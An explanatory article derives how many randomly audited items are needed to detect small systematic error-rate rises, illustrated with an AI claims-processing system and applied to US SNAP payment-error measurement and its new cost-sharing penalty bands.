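# Statistical power of random audits for detecting small systematic biases

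## How many items a random audit must check to find a small bias

A random audit checks items chosen by chance from a known population. A reviewer compares each item with what it should have been, and the auditor uses the share of errors in the sample to estimate the share in the whole population. Tax agencies audit returns this way, election officials audit ballots and accountants audit payments, and the same method works on an AI system's decisions. Random audits have trouble detecting systematic bias, a small error or tilt that recurs in the same direction across many items and so adds up instead of averaging out. Such a bias can do a lot of damage in total and still hardly show in a sample of ordinary size.

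Suppose an AI system processes a million routine claims a month, such as clinics' requests for payment, and normally gets 5% of them wrong. After an update, the error rate rises to 6%, which adds 10,000 wrong decisions a month. Someone who checks 100 claims should now expect six errors instead of five, but six would also be an ordinary result at a 5% error rate. People would have to check about 3,100 claims to tell the difference. If the rate rose only to 5.1%, they would have to check about 296,000, close to a third of the month's claims.

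Norris (2018), in *Sample Design for Audit Populations*, describes audits of MediCal, California's branch of the US Medicaid health programme, where one clinic's claims over three years can number a million and total tens of millions of dollars. Auditors cannot examine them all, so they take a sample, work out how much the state overpaid on it, and extrapolate to the rest.

### The quantities involved

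A system's baseline rate, p₀, is its error rate in normal operation, here 0.05. Its error rate after something has gone wrong is p₁. The effect size is δ = p₁ − p₀, and the auditor has to choose it before seeing any results, as the smallest rise worth knowing about. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a text on evaluating AI programming systems, warns against choosing too small an effect size, because an experiment sized to detect a gain that would change nobody's decision wastes its capacity.

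An audit can go wrong in two ways. It can signal a rise in the error rate when there has been none, and the chance of this is the false-alarm rate, α. It can also miss a real rise of δ, and the chance of this is β. The chance of detecting such a rise, 1 − β, is the audit's power. By convention, most people set α at 5% and power at 80%, which are also the defaults of the *power oneproportion* command in the statistics package Stata. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) use 5% in *When LLMs get significantly worse* but acknowledge that it has no deeper meaning. A 5% rate is rather loose for a monthly audit, because twelve separate tests of a system whose error rate has not risen produce at least one false alarm in 46% of years.

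### Deriving the formula

Suppose for now that reviewers never make mistakes, that errors occur independently across claims, and that the auditor draws a uniform sample, in which every claim has the same chance of selection. The alarm is one-sided, meaning that only a rise in errors sets it off.

Start with the noise. Each check gives a 1 (error) or a 0 (no error), and a result that equals 1 with probability p has variance p(1 − p). Variances of independent results add up, so the number of errors in n checks has variance np(1 − p). Divide the count by n to get the observed error rate, and its standard deviation, the standard error, comes out as

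√(p(1 − p)/n).

The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so an auditor must check four times as many items to halve it. *Using Statistical Sampling* (1992), a manual from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, gives an example using men whose weights have a standard deviation of 34 pounds. At 95% confidence, the average weight from a sample of 100 men has a margin of error of about 6.7 pounds, which falls to 3.3 pounds with a sample of 400.

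Next, put down an alarm line. In a healthy system the observed rate scatters around p₀ in roughly a bell curve. To keep false alarms at α, the line c has to lie z_α standard errors above p₀, where z_α is the point that a standard bell curve exceeds with probability α (1.645 for 5%):

c = p₀ + z_α√(p₀(1 − p₀)/n).

After the rise, the observed rate scatters around p₁ instead, with a slightly different standard error. For 80% power, 80% of that second curve must lie above the line, so the line has to be z_β standard errors below p₁, with z_β = 0.842:

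c = p₁ − z_β√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n).

Both expressions describe the same line. Set them equal, move p₀ across, and solve for n:

n = (z_α√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β√(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / δ².

*Sample sizes required*, part of a statistics handbook from the US standards agency NIST, uses the same formula. In its example, a factory manager must check 102 items to detect a rise in the defect rate from 10% to 20%, with a 5% false-alarm rate and a 10% risk of missing the rise. Because the bell curve only approximates the true distribution of a count, NIST also gives a correction that adds 1/δ items, for a total of 112. When δ is small, the correction is small relative to the sample.

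With a 5% baseline, a one-sided 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, the formula without the correction gives these numbers for the claims system:

| Rise in error rate | Claims to check | Errors expected at 5% | Errors expected after the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 150 | 7.5 | 15 |
| 2 points | 822 | 41 | 58 |
| 1 point | 3,118 | 156 | 187 |
| 0.5 points | 12,116 | 606 | 666 |
| 0.1 points | 295,547 | 14,777 | 15,073 |

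For the one-point rise, the alarm threshold is an error rate of 5.64%, which means 176 errors or more. A healthy system averages 156 errors and triggers the alarm about one time in twenty, while the degraded system averages 187 and triggers it about four times in five.

In the table, halving the rise from 1 point to 0.5 multiplies the sample by 3.9, and cutting it to a tenth multiplies the sample by 95. A pure inverse square would give 4 and 100. The figures differ slightly because p₁ moves closer to p₀ as δ shrinks. For small rises, the approximation n ≈ 6.2 × p₀(1 − p₀)/δ² is good enough. The sample grows this fast because δ stays the same however many claims people check, while the sampling noise shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. Detecting a rise half as large requires half the noise, which takes four times as many checks.

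Changing the power, the type of test or the false-alarm rate changes the constant in the formula, but the number of checks still varies with the inverse square of the bias. Raising the power from 80% to 90% requires about 39% more checks, using a two-sided test about 27% more, and lowering the false-alarm rate to 1% about 62% more. The baseline error rate matters more than any of these. The factor p₀(1 − p₀) is largest at an error rate of 50%, where detecting the same rise takes about five times as many checks as at 5%.

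### What a given sample can detect

Many auditors have a budget that fixes n, and they need to know the smallest bias they can detect with the chosen power. Solving the formula for δ gives this value, called the minimum detectable effect. In the claims example, it is about 6.2 points for 100 checks, 1.8 points for 1,000 and 0.55 points for 10,000.

A clean result is hard to interpret without first calculating the audit's power. An audit of 500 claims has a little under 30% power to detect a one-point rise, so about seven in ten such audits would come back clean even though the system had got worse.

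*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) gives some idea of how small the biases that matter in practice are for decisions made by language models. The study compared pairs of inputs that differed in one concept and measured how much the rate of positive decisions changed. The 52 biases it detected averaged 3.4 percentage points and ranged from 1.5 to 6.0, on samples of 766 to 2,500 pairs. Detecting a rise of 3.4 points takes about 300 checks from a baseline of 5%, but about 1,300 from a baseline of 50%. I would not take 3.4 points as the typical size of bias in such models, because a search with samples of this size mostly finds the larger effects and would have missed anything much below one point. Even among the 52 detected biases, a third had confidence intervals that included zero.

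### Scores and amounts of money

Reviewers do not always give a verdict of right or wrong. If they grade each item on a scale, the same derivation goes through with the standard deviation of the grades, σ, in place of √(p(1 − p)):

n = (z_α + z_β)²σ² / δ².

If scores on a scale from 0 to 100 have a standard deviation of 15, detecting a one-point fall in the average takes about 1,400 graded items. Detecting a half-point fall takes about 5,600, because the number of items needed is inversely proportional to the square of the fall.

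If the system's answers vary from run to run, part of σ is noise within each item, and running each item several times can average it out. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a worked example by Miller (2024) in which taking more responses per question cut the minimum detectable effect from 13.2% to 7.5% with the same model and questions.

A bias in dollar amounts is usually harder to find than one in error counts. GAO notes that totals and averages generally need larger samples than proportions, because amounts vary more. Norris gives a way to calculate how much larger the sample must be when the auditor knows every claimed amount but none of the errors. If a wrong claim is wrong in full, and errors are equally likely in large and small claims, the variance of the wrongly paid amount is very nearly the error rate times the average squared claim, minus the square of the product of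 the error rate and the average claim. For example, if claims average $80 with a standard deviation of $60 and the error rate is 5%, the average wrong payment per claim is $4, with a standard deviation of $22. A one-percentage-point rise in the error rate increases that average by only 80 cents. Finding that rise in the dollar amounts takes about 1.6 times as many checks as finding it in the error count.

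### When the baseline is itself an estimate

So far the 5% has been a known fact. Often it is only the result of an earlier audit, with noise of its own. The variance of a difference between two independent samples is the sum of their variances, so with equal samples the noise variance doubles. That is the factor 2 in the formula that *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026), a study of language models in high-stakes decisions, uses for its minimum detectable effect:

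δ = (z_α/2 + z_β)√(2p̄(1 − p̄)/n),

where n is the size of each sample, p̄ is the average of the two rates, and z_α/2 replaces z_α because the test is two-sided. In the one-sided claims example, a rise from 5% to 6% takes about 6,400 checks before the update and another 6,400 after it, where 3,118 were enough with a known baseline. A long record helps. If the earlier sample is ten times the size of the new one, the new one needs only about 10% more checks than it would with a known baseline.

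An auditor who can still run the old version of the system has a much better option, which is to give both versions the same claims. Kübler and colleagues developed this for engineers who compress a language model and want to know whether it has got worse. They run both models on the same N questions and look only at the questions where one model is right and the other wrong. Call the share of such questions p_flip. The sample needed is then

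N = (z_α + z_β)² × p_flip / δ².

At the values they consider typical, an accuracy near 50% and a flip share near 10%, the noise variance is about a fifth of what two independent samples would give. Their tests found observed drops in accuracy as small as 0.3 percentage points to be statistically significant. It is easier for an observed drop to reach significance than for a test to have high power to detect a true drop of the same size. By the formula, an 80% chance of detecting a true drop of 0.3 points at a flip share of 10% takes about 69,000 questions.

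For the claims system, a paired comparison could greatly reduce the number of claims people have to read. Suppose the old and new versions differ in correctness on 2% of claims. Detecting a one-point rise then takes about 1,200 claims, but people only have to read those on which the versions decided differently, since identical decisions are right or wrong together. That might be as few as 25 claims, though the bell curve is only a rough approximation for so few. A paired comparison measures only the effect of the update, so it won't detect a problem if the incoming claims have changed and both versions now handle them badly.

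### Why population size hardly matters

None of the formulas for error rates includes the number of claims in the population, because the noise in a sample depends only on how often errors occur and how many items people check. GAO rejects the idea that a sample must be a fixed percentage of the population.

Population size matters when the sample is a large share of the population. If the formula gives n and the population has N items, the adjusted sample is n/(1 + n/N). In GAO's table, a first estimate of 100 items falls to 50 in a population of 100, to 91 in a population of 1,000 and to 99 in one of 10,000; from 20,000 upwards it stays at 100. The manual advises ignoring the correction when the sample is 5% of the population or less. For a one-point rise in a month of a million claims, the correction reduces the sample from 3,118 to 3,108. For a 0.1-point rise, it reduces the sample from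 296,000 to about 228,000. The correction applies only if the question concerns that month's claims alone. An auditor who wants to know how the system will treat next month's claims has to use the uncorrected sample size.

A rule like "review 1% of everything" therefore detects small biases much better in large populations than in small ones. With a million claims, it requires 10,000 checks and gives a minimum detectable effect of about half a percentage point. A small office with 10,000 claims would check only 100 and could miss a doubling of its error rate.

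### Errors that should never happen

The number of items an audit must check grows with the inverse square of the bias because new errors are hard to tell from the ones that were there all along. If an error never occurs in normal operation, such as a payment to a clinic that does not exist, finding one instance is enough to prove the bias.

If an error never occurs without the bias, finding one instance is enough to detect the bias. When a share p of claims has the error, n independent checks all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% gives n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p), which is about 3/p for small p. If one claim in a thousand has the error, an audit needs about 3,000 checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one instance. Detecting a 0.1-point increase over a 5% baseline takes 296,000 checks for only an 80% chance of success.

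GAO calls this discovery sampling and recommends it for fraud. In its example, an auditor wants a 95% chance of finding at least one error if 1% of a population of 500 items is wrong. The auditor must check 225 items, fewer than the 300 given by the 3/p rule, because the sample is such a large share of the population. Drug-safety researchers use the same rule in reverse. If n patients show no case of a side effect, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its frequency is 3/n. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes this "rule of 3" as a regulatory requirement and notes that it can make an effect nobody has observed look more common than it is. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* restricts the rule to samples above 30 and adds that zero events mean little unless one knows how thoroughly researchers looked for them.

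Proving that an error exists takes fewer checks than persuading a doubter that it doesn't. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2024), which studies how many observations it takes to tell two distributions apart, includes the example of a coin that never lands heads and a coin that does so with a small probability ε. If the second coin is the unlikely one beforehand, a number of tosses proportional to 1/ε is enough to tell them apart to a reasonable standard. If the coin that never lands heads is the unlikely one, it takes more tosses, by a factor that grows with the logarithm of how unlikely it was.

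### Why a cleverer test does not help

The test used so far counts the errors and raises the alarm above a set number, and no other analysis of the same yes-or-no results is better at detecting a small rise in the error rate. The Neyman–Pearson lemma proves that, for a given false-alarm rate, no test has more power than one based on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the results if the error rate is p₁ divided by their probability if it is p₀. For independent checks, this ratio depends only on the number of errors and increases with it, so a threshold on the count is equivalent to a threshold on the ratio.

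Information theory gives a second route to the same conclusion, which does without the bell curve. The relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much evidence one check provides on average in favour of p₁ over p₀ when p₁ is the truth:

D = p₁ ln(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)).

Over n independent checks the evidence adds up to nD. Among the lower bounds on missed detections collected by Bruno, Vandenbroucque and Esposito (2026), in *Finite-Sample Binary Hypothesis Testing via Rényi Divergences*, there is one that uses only this quantity and holds for every possible test:

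β ≥ 1 − (nD + ln 2)/ln(1/α).

Put in α = 0.05 and β = 0.2, and n has to be at least 1.70/D. What remains is to see how D depends on δ. Write p₁ as p₀ + δ and expand the logarithms. The errors contribute +δ, the correct decisions contribute −δ, and the two cancel. The first terms to survive are the squared ones:

D ≈ δ² / (2p₀(1 − p₀)).

So every test needs at least about 3.4 × p₀(1 − p₀)/δ² checks. Halving the bias quadruples this minimum, because each check then provides a quarter as much evidence. The exact bound is about 1,700 checks for the one-point rise and about 163,000 for the 0.1-point rise, a little over half of what the counting test uses. The gap exists because the bound is loose, since the lemma has already ruled out a better test. Bruno and colleagues derive generally tighter bounds from a related family of divergences.

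If an error never happens at baseline (p₀ = 0), a single occurrence is infinitely strong evidence of bias, so D is infinite and this bound no longer restricts the number of items. The divergence in the other direction, which measures the evidence from seeing no errors, is −ln(1 − p), or roughly p when p is small. Because this is proportional to the error rate rather than its square, the required number of items scales as 1/p. To improve on inverse-square scaling for ordinary errors, an auditor needs different data, such as the paired runs above.

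### Harm done before detection

A small bias does less harm per month than a large one, but more harm in total before an audit can detect it, because collecting enough evidence takes longer. Suppose people check a fixed random share f of all claims. To collect n checks, they have to let n/f claims go through, and a share δ of those are errors that the old system would not have made. This means nδ/f excess errors have occurred by the time the audit has its sample. Since n is proportional to 1/δ², that total is proportional to 1/(fδ).

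At a review share of 1%, which is 10,000 checks a month for the claims system:

| Rise in error rate | Time to collect the sample | Excess errors by then |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | half a day | 750 |
| 2 points | 2.5 days | 1,600 |
| 1 point | 9.5 days | 3,100 |
| 0.5 points | 5 weeks | 6,100 |
| 0.1 points | 2.5 years | 29,600 |

The last row is optimistic, if anything. It assumes that the baseline stays at exactly 5% for two and a half years, during which the operator would presumably update the system several times. Even then, the audit has a 20% chance of missing the rise. After one year, when the auditor has done 120,000 checks and the system has made 12,000 excess errors, a single test has a power of about 48%. A sequential test, which the auditor updates as results come in, can stop sooner when the evidence happens to be strong, but the number of checks it needs still scales with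 the inverse square of the rise.

Doubling the review share, f, halves the harm. Only random checks count towards f, not reviews of items chosen because they looked risky. An auditor who concentrates on risky items therefore needs to give every other item a minimum chance of selection.

When an error never occurs normally, finding one is enough to reveal a fault. If the fault affects a fraction p of claims, auditors must check about 3/p claims for a 95% chance of finding an error. If they review a fraction f of all claims, about 3/(pf) claims will have been processed by then, containing about 3/f errors. At a 1% review rate, that is about 300 errors, whether the fault affects one claim in 100 or one in 100,000.

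### Reviewers who make mistakes

Human reviewers miss errors and also see errors where there are none. Suppose they catch 80% of the real errors (their sensitivity) and correctly pass 98% of the good claims (their specificity). The rate of errors they report is then

0.80p + 0.02(1 − p) = 0.02 + 0.78p.

When the true rate p rises by δ, the reported rate rises by only 0.78δ. Because n is inversely proportional to the square of that shift, it grows by a factor of 1/0.78², or about 1.6. The false positives also add noise. At a true rate of 5%, reviewers report 5.9%, and about a third of the claims they flag are fine. With both effects included, detecting the one-point rise takes about 5,900 checks instead of 3,118.

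Reviewer mistakes increase the number of checks needed far more when the audit is looking for errors that should never happen. If reviewers wrongly flag 2% of good claims, a single flag no longer proves anything. The effective baseline becomes 2%, and the number of checks again grows with the inverse square of the bias. Detecting a fault in one claim out of a thousand would then take around 200,000 checks instead of 3,000. Carefully rechecking every flagged claim removes most of this problem, and takes little work when flags are few.

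A larger sample can compensate for a constant rate of reviewer mistakes, but not for a changing one. If reviewers get stricter and their false-positive rate goes from 2% to 3%, the reported error rate rises by 0.95 points, more than it would after a true rise of one point. GAO gives the example of weighing men on a scale that is a pound off. The average will be a pound off whether the auditor weighs 100 men or all of them. To tell whether the reviewers or the system changed, an auditor has to test the reviewers, for example with claims whose correct outcome is already known.

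### Errors that come in clusters

Errors often share a cause, such as one clinic's badly designed form, so claims from the same clinic tend to be right or wrong together. GAO calls selecting groups of items cluster sampling and illustrates it with the folders in a filing drawer. Pulling a whole folder is convenient, but the auditor learns less from a clinic's second claim than from its first.

Let ρ be the correlation between two claims in the same batch, and m the number of claims per batch. The variance of the number of errors in a batch has m terms for the single claims and m(m − 1) terms for the pairs, each pair contributing ρ times as much as a single claim. The total is larger than for independent claims by the factor

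1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Even a weak correlation between errors in the same batch can nearly double the number of checks needed. With batches of 20 and ρ = 0.05, the factor is 1.95, so an audit of 3,118 claims has an effective sample size of about 1,600, and detecting the one-point rise takes about 6,100 checks. Drawing claims individually from the whole month avoids this increase, even if the errors themselves come in clusters.

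If clusters make the true error rate vary from month to month, a larger sample from one month is not enough to detect a small bias. Suppose a healthy system's monthly error rate has a standard deviation of 0.2 points because some months bring more awkward forms. Even a reviewer who read all million claims could not tell from one month whether a 0.1-point excess was a lasting bias or an unlucky month. At the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, detecting the bias would take about 25 months of data.

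## US food-aid error rates: small samples and narrow penalty bands

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), formerly food stamps, helped about 22.2 million low-income US households buy food in fiscal 2023. Each year the states and the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) check a random sample of these households to estimate what share of the benefit money was overpaid or underpaid. From October 2027, that estimate will determine what share of the benefits each state must pay. A difference of 0.15 percentage points in the estimate can cost a large state more than a billion dollars, but a typical state's sample can't reliably detect a difference smaller than about 2.7 points.

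### How the states and USDA estimate the rate

Every month, each state draws a random sample of the households receiving SNAP. State reviewers check each case file, interview the household again and work out what it should have received that month. If the payment was off by more than a set tolerance ($54 in fiscal 2023, $58 in 2026), the whole difference counts as an error. Smaller differences count as zero. The payment error rate is the sum of overpayments and underpayments divided by all benefits paid, so the two don't cancel out. Because errors are weighted by dollar amount, a few large mistakes can change the rate a lot. APHSA, the association of state agencies, opens *What to Know About the SNAP Payment Error Rate* (2026) by noting that the rate does not measure fraud.

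State reviewers completed 45,467 of these reviews in fiscal 2023, or about one for every 490 households. Federal reviewers then rechecked roughly a third of them, from 155 cases in Delaware to 428 in Wisconsin. The regulation, eCFR's *Determination of State agency program performance*, combines the two sets of findings with a regression formula:

y′ = y + b(X − x).

Here y is the average error per case that federal reviewers found in the cases they rechecked, x is the average the state found in those same cases, and X is the average the state found in its full sample. The coefficient b is how much the federal finding tends to rise for each extra dollar in the state's finding. USDA does this calculation separately for overpayments and underpayments, then divides by the average benefit.

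Suppose a state finds an average overpayment of $30 in its full sample. In the rechecked cases, the state finds $28 and the federal reviewers find $31. If b is 1, the estimate is $31 + ($30 − $28) = $33, or 10% of an average benefit of $330. The formula corrects for errors that state reviewers miss and for a recheck that happens to draw cases with less error than the full sample.

This makes the estimate much more precise than the number of federal rechecks suggests. With n state reviews, m rechecks and a correlation r between the two sets of findings, the variance of the estimate is approximately

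σ²[(1 − r²)/m + r²/n],

where σ is the standard deviation of the federal findings. With 1,000 state reviews, 350 rechecks and a correlation of 0.95, the estimate is about as precise as one from 850 federal reviews. The published figures fit this. In USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) Quality Control Annual Report Fiscal Year 2023* (2025), the national rate has a standard error of 0.23 points in the states' own figures and 0.25 after the federal recheck. If only the rechecked cases counted, it would be about 0.37.

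The recheck can still change a result considerably. Nevada reported an error rate of 5.40% for 2023, but its official rate was 6.71%. The official rate was higher than the reported one in 45 of 51 jurisdictions (the 50 states and Washington, D.C.). USDA also raises a state's rate if the state completes less than 98% of its required sample. It adds 2(1 − C) standard errors, where C is the share completed. At 80% completion and a standard error of one point, that adds 0.4 points. Delaware completed so few reviews that USDA assigned it a rate.

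### The bands in the 2025 law

Until 2025, the federal government paid for all SNAP benefits. Section 10105 of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, enacted that July, makes states pay a share that depends on their payment error rate. KLRD's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program Quality Control* (2026), a briefing from the Kansas legislature's research office, sets out the schedule, and Bergh and Rosenbaum (2026), in *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift’s Harm to Low-Income Families*, count the states in each band on 2025 rates:

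| Payment error rate | State's share of benefits | States, on 2025 rates |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | 0% | 9 |
| 6% to under 8% | 5% | 6 |
| 8% to under 10% | 10% | 16 |
| 10% to under 13.33% | 15% | 13 |
| 13.33% or more | 15%, after a temporary exemption | 6 and Washington, D.C. |

Payments start in fiscal 2028, which begins in October 2027. That year, a state may use either its 2025 or its 2026 error rate. After that, the rate from three years earlier applies, so the 2026 rate sets the share for 2029. The exemption covers states whose rate, multiplied by 1.5, is at least 20%. A rate that high in 2025 postpones payment until at least fiscal 2029, and one that high in 2026 postpones it until 2030.

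Bergh and Rosenbaum, who work at the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities and want Congress to repeal the cost shift, estimate that it will move about $9 billion in costs from the federal budget to the states in fiscal 2028, including $1.9 billion to California. Nebraska, with an error rate of 5.90%, would owe about $20 million a year if its rate were 0.1 points higher. New York's rate of 13.18% puts it in the 15% band, at about $1.15 billion. If its rate had been 0.15 points higher, New York would have qualified for the exemption.

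### How much of the bill depends on luck

In *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance*, Bauer and Schanzenbach (2026) compared the width of these bands with the noise in the estimates, using rates for fiscal 2023, the latest year with published standard errors. The average state had a standard error of 1.1 percentage points, so its 95% confidence interval was about 4.4 points wide, more than twice the width of a 2-point band. The interval fell inside a single band for only 11 states and Washington, D.C. Three of those states had very low rates, while the other eight and Washington, D.C., had very high ones.

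For each state, they then estimated how a different sample could have changed the result. They used a bell curve centred on the measured rate, with the standard error as its spread, and calculated how much of the curve fell into each band. Montana, at 6.04%, had a 47.8% chance of paying nothing and a 51.8% chance of paying 5%. California, at 13.40%, had a 52.1% chance of the exemption and a 47.5% chance of paying 15%, or more than $1.6 billion on that year's benefits. Nebraska, at 7.06%, would most likely have paid 5%, but it had a 10.4% chance of paying nothing and a 13.1% chance of paying 10%.

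These figures are not forecasts, as Bauer and Schanzenbach acknowledge. The method treats the measured rate as the true one, while a full Bayesian analysis would pull the most extreme rates towards the average. Montana and California have nearly even odds of landing in the wrong band because their measured rates happened to fall next to a threshold. But even a state in the middle of a band, with a true rate of 7% and a standard error of 1.1 points, would land in the wrong band 36% of the time.

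Bauer and Schanzenbach say that a change in a state's rate from one year to the next is more likely to reflect luck than better or worse administration. USDA's figures only partly support this. If true rates had stayed the same between 2022 and 2023, and the standard errors were similar in both years, the median state's rate would have moved by about one point. It moved by 1.7 points. Six states moved by more than six points, including New Jersey, which went from 6.24% to 35.70%, and sampling noise can't explain changes of that size. It can explain changes of a point or two. Bergh and Rosenbaum note that nearly a quarter of states lowered their rate by at least a point between 2024 and 2025, but about 26% would have done so even if no state's true rate had changed.

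### Detecting a one-point change

By the sample-size formula in the previous section, a one-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power can detect a difference of 2.49 standard errors. For the average state, that means:

- about 2.7 points between its true rate and a fixed threshold,
- about 3.9 points between two years, because both estimates are noisy.

The average slightly understates the precision for states near the 6% line, because low error rates are measured with less noise. Among the 14 states with measured error rates between 5% and 7.5% in 2023, the median standard error was about 0.75 points. This gives a detectable difference of 1.9 points from the threshold, which is still almost the full width of a penalty band.

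The average state would need about 7,500 reviews a year, instead of 1,000, to detect a one-point difference from a threshold. Federal rechecks would also have to grow by a factor of 7.5. A review takes about nine hours, and Bauer and Schanzenbach estimate that the whole system costs about $100 million a year. If costs rise in proportion, the larger samples would cost about $750 million a year. This is a lot to spend on measurement, but only about 8% of the $9 billion to be allocated using the measurements in the first year.

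A large population does not give a state a more precise error rate. California had 69 times as many SNAP households as Montana in 2023 but completed only about one and a half times as many reviews. Its standard error was 1.26 points, compared with 0.74 in Montana, partly because errors are more common in California. The national rate is much more precise because it draws on every state's sample, but small changes in it are still hard to interpret. The 0.31-point fall between 2024 and 2025 is less than one standard error of the difference, if the national rate's standard error has stayed near its 2023 level.

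Averaging several years of data would be a cheaper way to cut the noise, since it needs no extra reviews. Three years of data would reduce the average standard error to about 0.64 points and the detectable difference to 1.6 points. But a state that fixed its problems would wait longer for the full benefit.

### Point estimate or lower bound

USDA's older penalty, which is still in force alongside the cost shift, allows for sampling noise. A state becomes liable only if, for two years in a row, there is a 95% statistical probability that its error rate exceeds 105% of the national rate. In 2023 the national rate was 11.68%, so the threshold was 12.26%. For a state with a standard error of 1.1 percentage points, the year counted toward liability only if its measured error rate was above about 14.1%.

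This rule makes false alarms very rare, but it also lowers power. A state whose true rate was exactly at the limit would be found over it by chance in one year out of 20, and in two given consecutive years only one time in 400. A state with a true rate of 15% would be found over the limit about 80% of the time in each year, and about 64% of the time in both.

The new rule uses the measured rate (the point estimate) without allowing for its uncertainty. A state whose true rate is exactly 6% has an even chance of being billed. A state with a true rate of 5.5% should never pay, but with a standard error of 0.75 points, its measured rate would be 6% or more about one year in four.

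The new bills are also far larger. Under the old rule, a state's liability is 10% of the amount by which its error rate exceeds 6%, multiplied by its total benefits. Seven jurisdictions incurred a total of $102 million for 2023. Pennsylvania, with an error rate of 16.61%, was liable for $39.5 million of that. Fifteen per cent of its benefits that year would have been about $558 million, 14 times as much.

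Congress could apply the lower-bound test to the new bands. A state with a standard error of 0.75 points would then start paying at a measured rate of about 7.2% instead of 6%. States with noisier estimates would get a larger allowance. Wyoming, which completed 303 reviews in 2023 and had a standard error of 1.71 points, could have a measured rate as high as 8.8% and pay nothing. Because states do their own reviews, USDA would have to enforce minimum sample sizes strictly, or some states would profit from doing fewer reviews.

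Replacing the bands with a sliding scale would make states' bills only slightly less random. Under the bands, a state pays, on average, about 2.5% of benefits for each additional point of error between 5% and 11%. On a sliding scale with that slope, a standard error of 1.1 points would make a state's bill vary with a standard deviation of about 2.75% of its benefits. Under the present bands, the standard deviation is about 3% for a state in the middle of a band. With a sliding scale, a hundredth of a point could no longer change a bill substantially, but most of the random variation would remain because the charge per point is so high relative to the precision of the estimate. Bauer and Schanzenbach think that neither a delay nor a switch to confidence intervals would be enough, and they want full federal funding restored.

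### Does the rule reward better administration?

Supporters of the cost shift argue that states had too little reason to prevent errors while the federal government paid for them. Turman (2026), in *States Are Working to Reduce SNAP Payment Errors*, opposes any delay because he says it would let states with high error rates keep billing federal taxpayers, and he points to preliminary rates for fiscal 2026 that are lower in 38 states and Washington, D.C. Rachidi (2026), in *Why Congress Shouldn’t Change SNAP’s New Payment Error Approach*, emphasises that improper payments harm poor households. Underpaid families go short, and overpaid ones usually have to repay the money, even when the state made the mistake.

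Sampling noise weakens the incentive to reduce errors less than Bauer and Schanzenbach suggest. Because the measured error rate varies around the true rate, a state that lowers its true rate is more likely to land in a lower penalty band, even if the true rate doesn't cross a threshold. With a standard error of 1.1 percentage points, a cut from 7% to 6% lowers the average bill from about 5% of benefits to about 2.7%. For a state that issues $1 billion in benefits, this saves about $23 million a year. The state can't count on seeing a result in any particular year, though, because its measured rate would still rise about 26% of the time after a true improvement of one point.

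Turman's count of states with falling error rates is stronger evidence than any single state's rate. If nothing had changed, rates should have fallen in about half of the 51 jurisdictions, and the chance of a fall in 39 or more is below one in a thousand. This holds only if he compares preliminary rates for both years. The federal recheck raises nearly every state's figure, so preliminary rates for 2026 would mostly look lower than official rates for 2025 even without any improvement. Even a real fall would not show that the penalty caused it.

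At the top of the scale, the incentive to reduce errors disappears or reverses. A state that cuts its rate from 12% to 11% still pays 15%. Until the exemption ends, a state just below 13.33% would save money by making more errors. Florida's official rate for 2025 was 12.97%, which would cost it about $900 million in fiscal 2028. Its preliminary average for 2026 had reached 14.61% by May, according to WLRN's *Florida SNAP error rates are on the rise* (2026). If the final rate stays that high, Florida qualifies for the exemption until 2030. New Jersey cut its rate from 14.33% to 6.86% in a year and may now owe around $100 million.

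The most serious objection is that the payment error rate misses eligible families whom a state wrongly turns away, because reviewers sample only households that receive SNAP. A state can lower its rate by demanding more paperwork from people with complicated finances, and a larger sample would only measure that lower rate more precisely. USDA samples denials and terminations separately, and found a case or procedural error in 44.5% of them in 2023. That figure includes faulty notices and missed procedures as well as wrong decisions, and states face no comparable penalty for these errors.

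SNAP participation has fallen much faster than the Congressional Budget Office expected. Truthout's *SNAP Participation Losses Far Exceed CBO’s Estimates* puts the loss at about 5.5 million people in the year after the law passed and says the most likely reason for the excess is new barriers in states worried about the cost shift. That is plausible, but participation totals don't show how much of the decline came from wrongful denials rather than from the law's other eligibility cuts or people no longer needing help.

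### Using AI to correct errors before payment

Many states now use statistical models to choose cases for a second check before paying benefits. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, used a simulation to test whether a language model could make these checks cheaper. The language model would read each case file and flag discrepancies, such as a pay stub that doesn't match the income a caseworker entered.

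The simulation used public quality control records for fiscal 2024, in which reviewers had already identified the errors. It compared checking the riskiest cases first, checking only the AI's flags, and combining the two. Chohlas-Wood assumed that a reviewer takes ten minutes to search an unflagged part of a case and corrects the errors there half the time, but takes five minutes to check a flagged item and corrects 80% of the real errors. He also assumed that the AI would flag 80% of the errors visible in the file and that 80% of its flags would be right.

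Of the 27 jurisdictions that started with error rates at or above 6%, the combined method brought 26 below 6%, risk scores alone 25, and AI flags alone 19. Where both the combined method and risk scores alone reached the target, risk scores typically took about seven times as much reviewer time as the combined method. AI flags alone did worse because case files don't show jobs that applicants never mentioned.

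The factor of seven depends heavily on the assumptions, because no language model read a case file. Changing which errors the AI can detect changed its result from 19 jurisdictions to between 14 and 27, although the combined method stayed cheaper than risk scores in most places under every scenario. The public records also omit households found ineligible, so the simulated states started with lower error rates than their official ones. Florida hired a company in September 2026 to use machine learning to look for errors. WLRN's suggestion that the effort has backfired is premature because the rates it cites end in May and rose by only 0.12 points over the last two monthly updates, about a tenth of a standard error.

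The simulation counts a state as successful once its calculated rate falls below the 6% target, but the law uses an estimate from a new sample. With a standard error of 0.75 points, a state with a true rate of 5.9% would still have a 45% chance of measuring at 6% or more. To have a 90% chance of avoiding payment, it would need a true rate of about 5.0%, so it would have to correct considerably more errors than the simulation's minimum.

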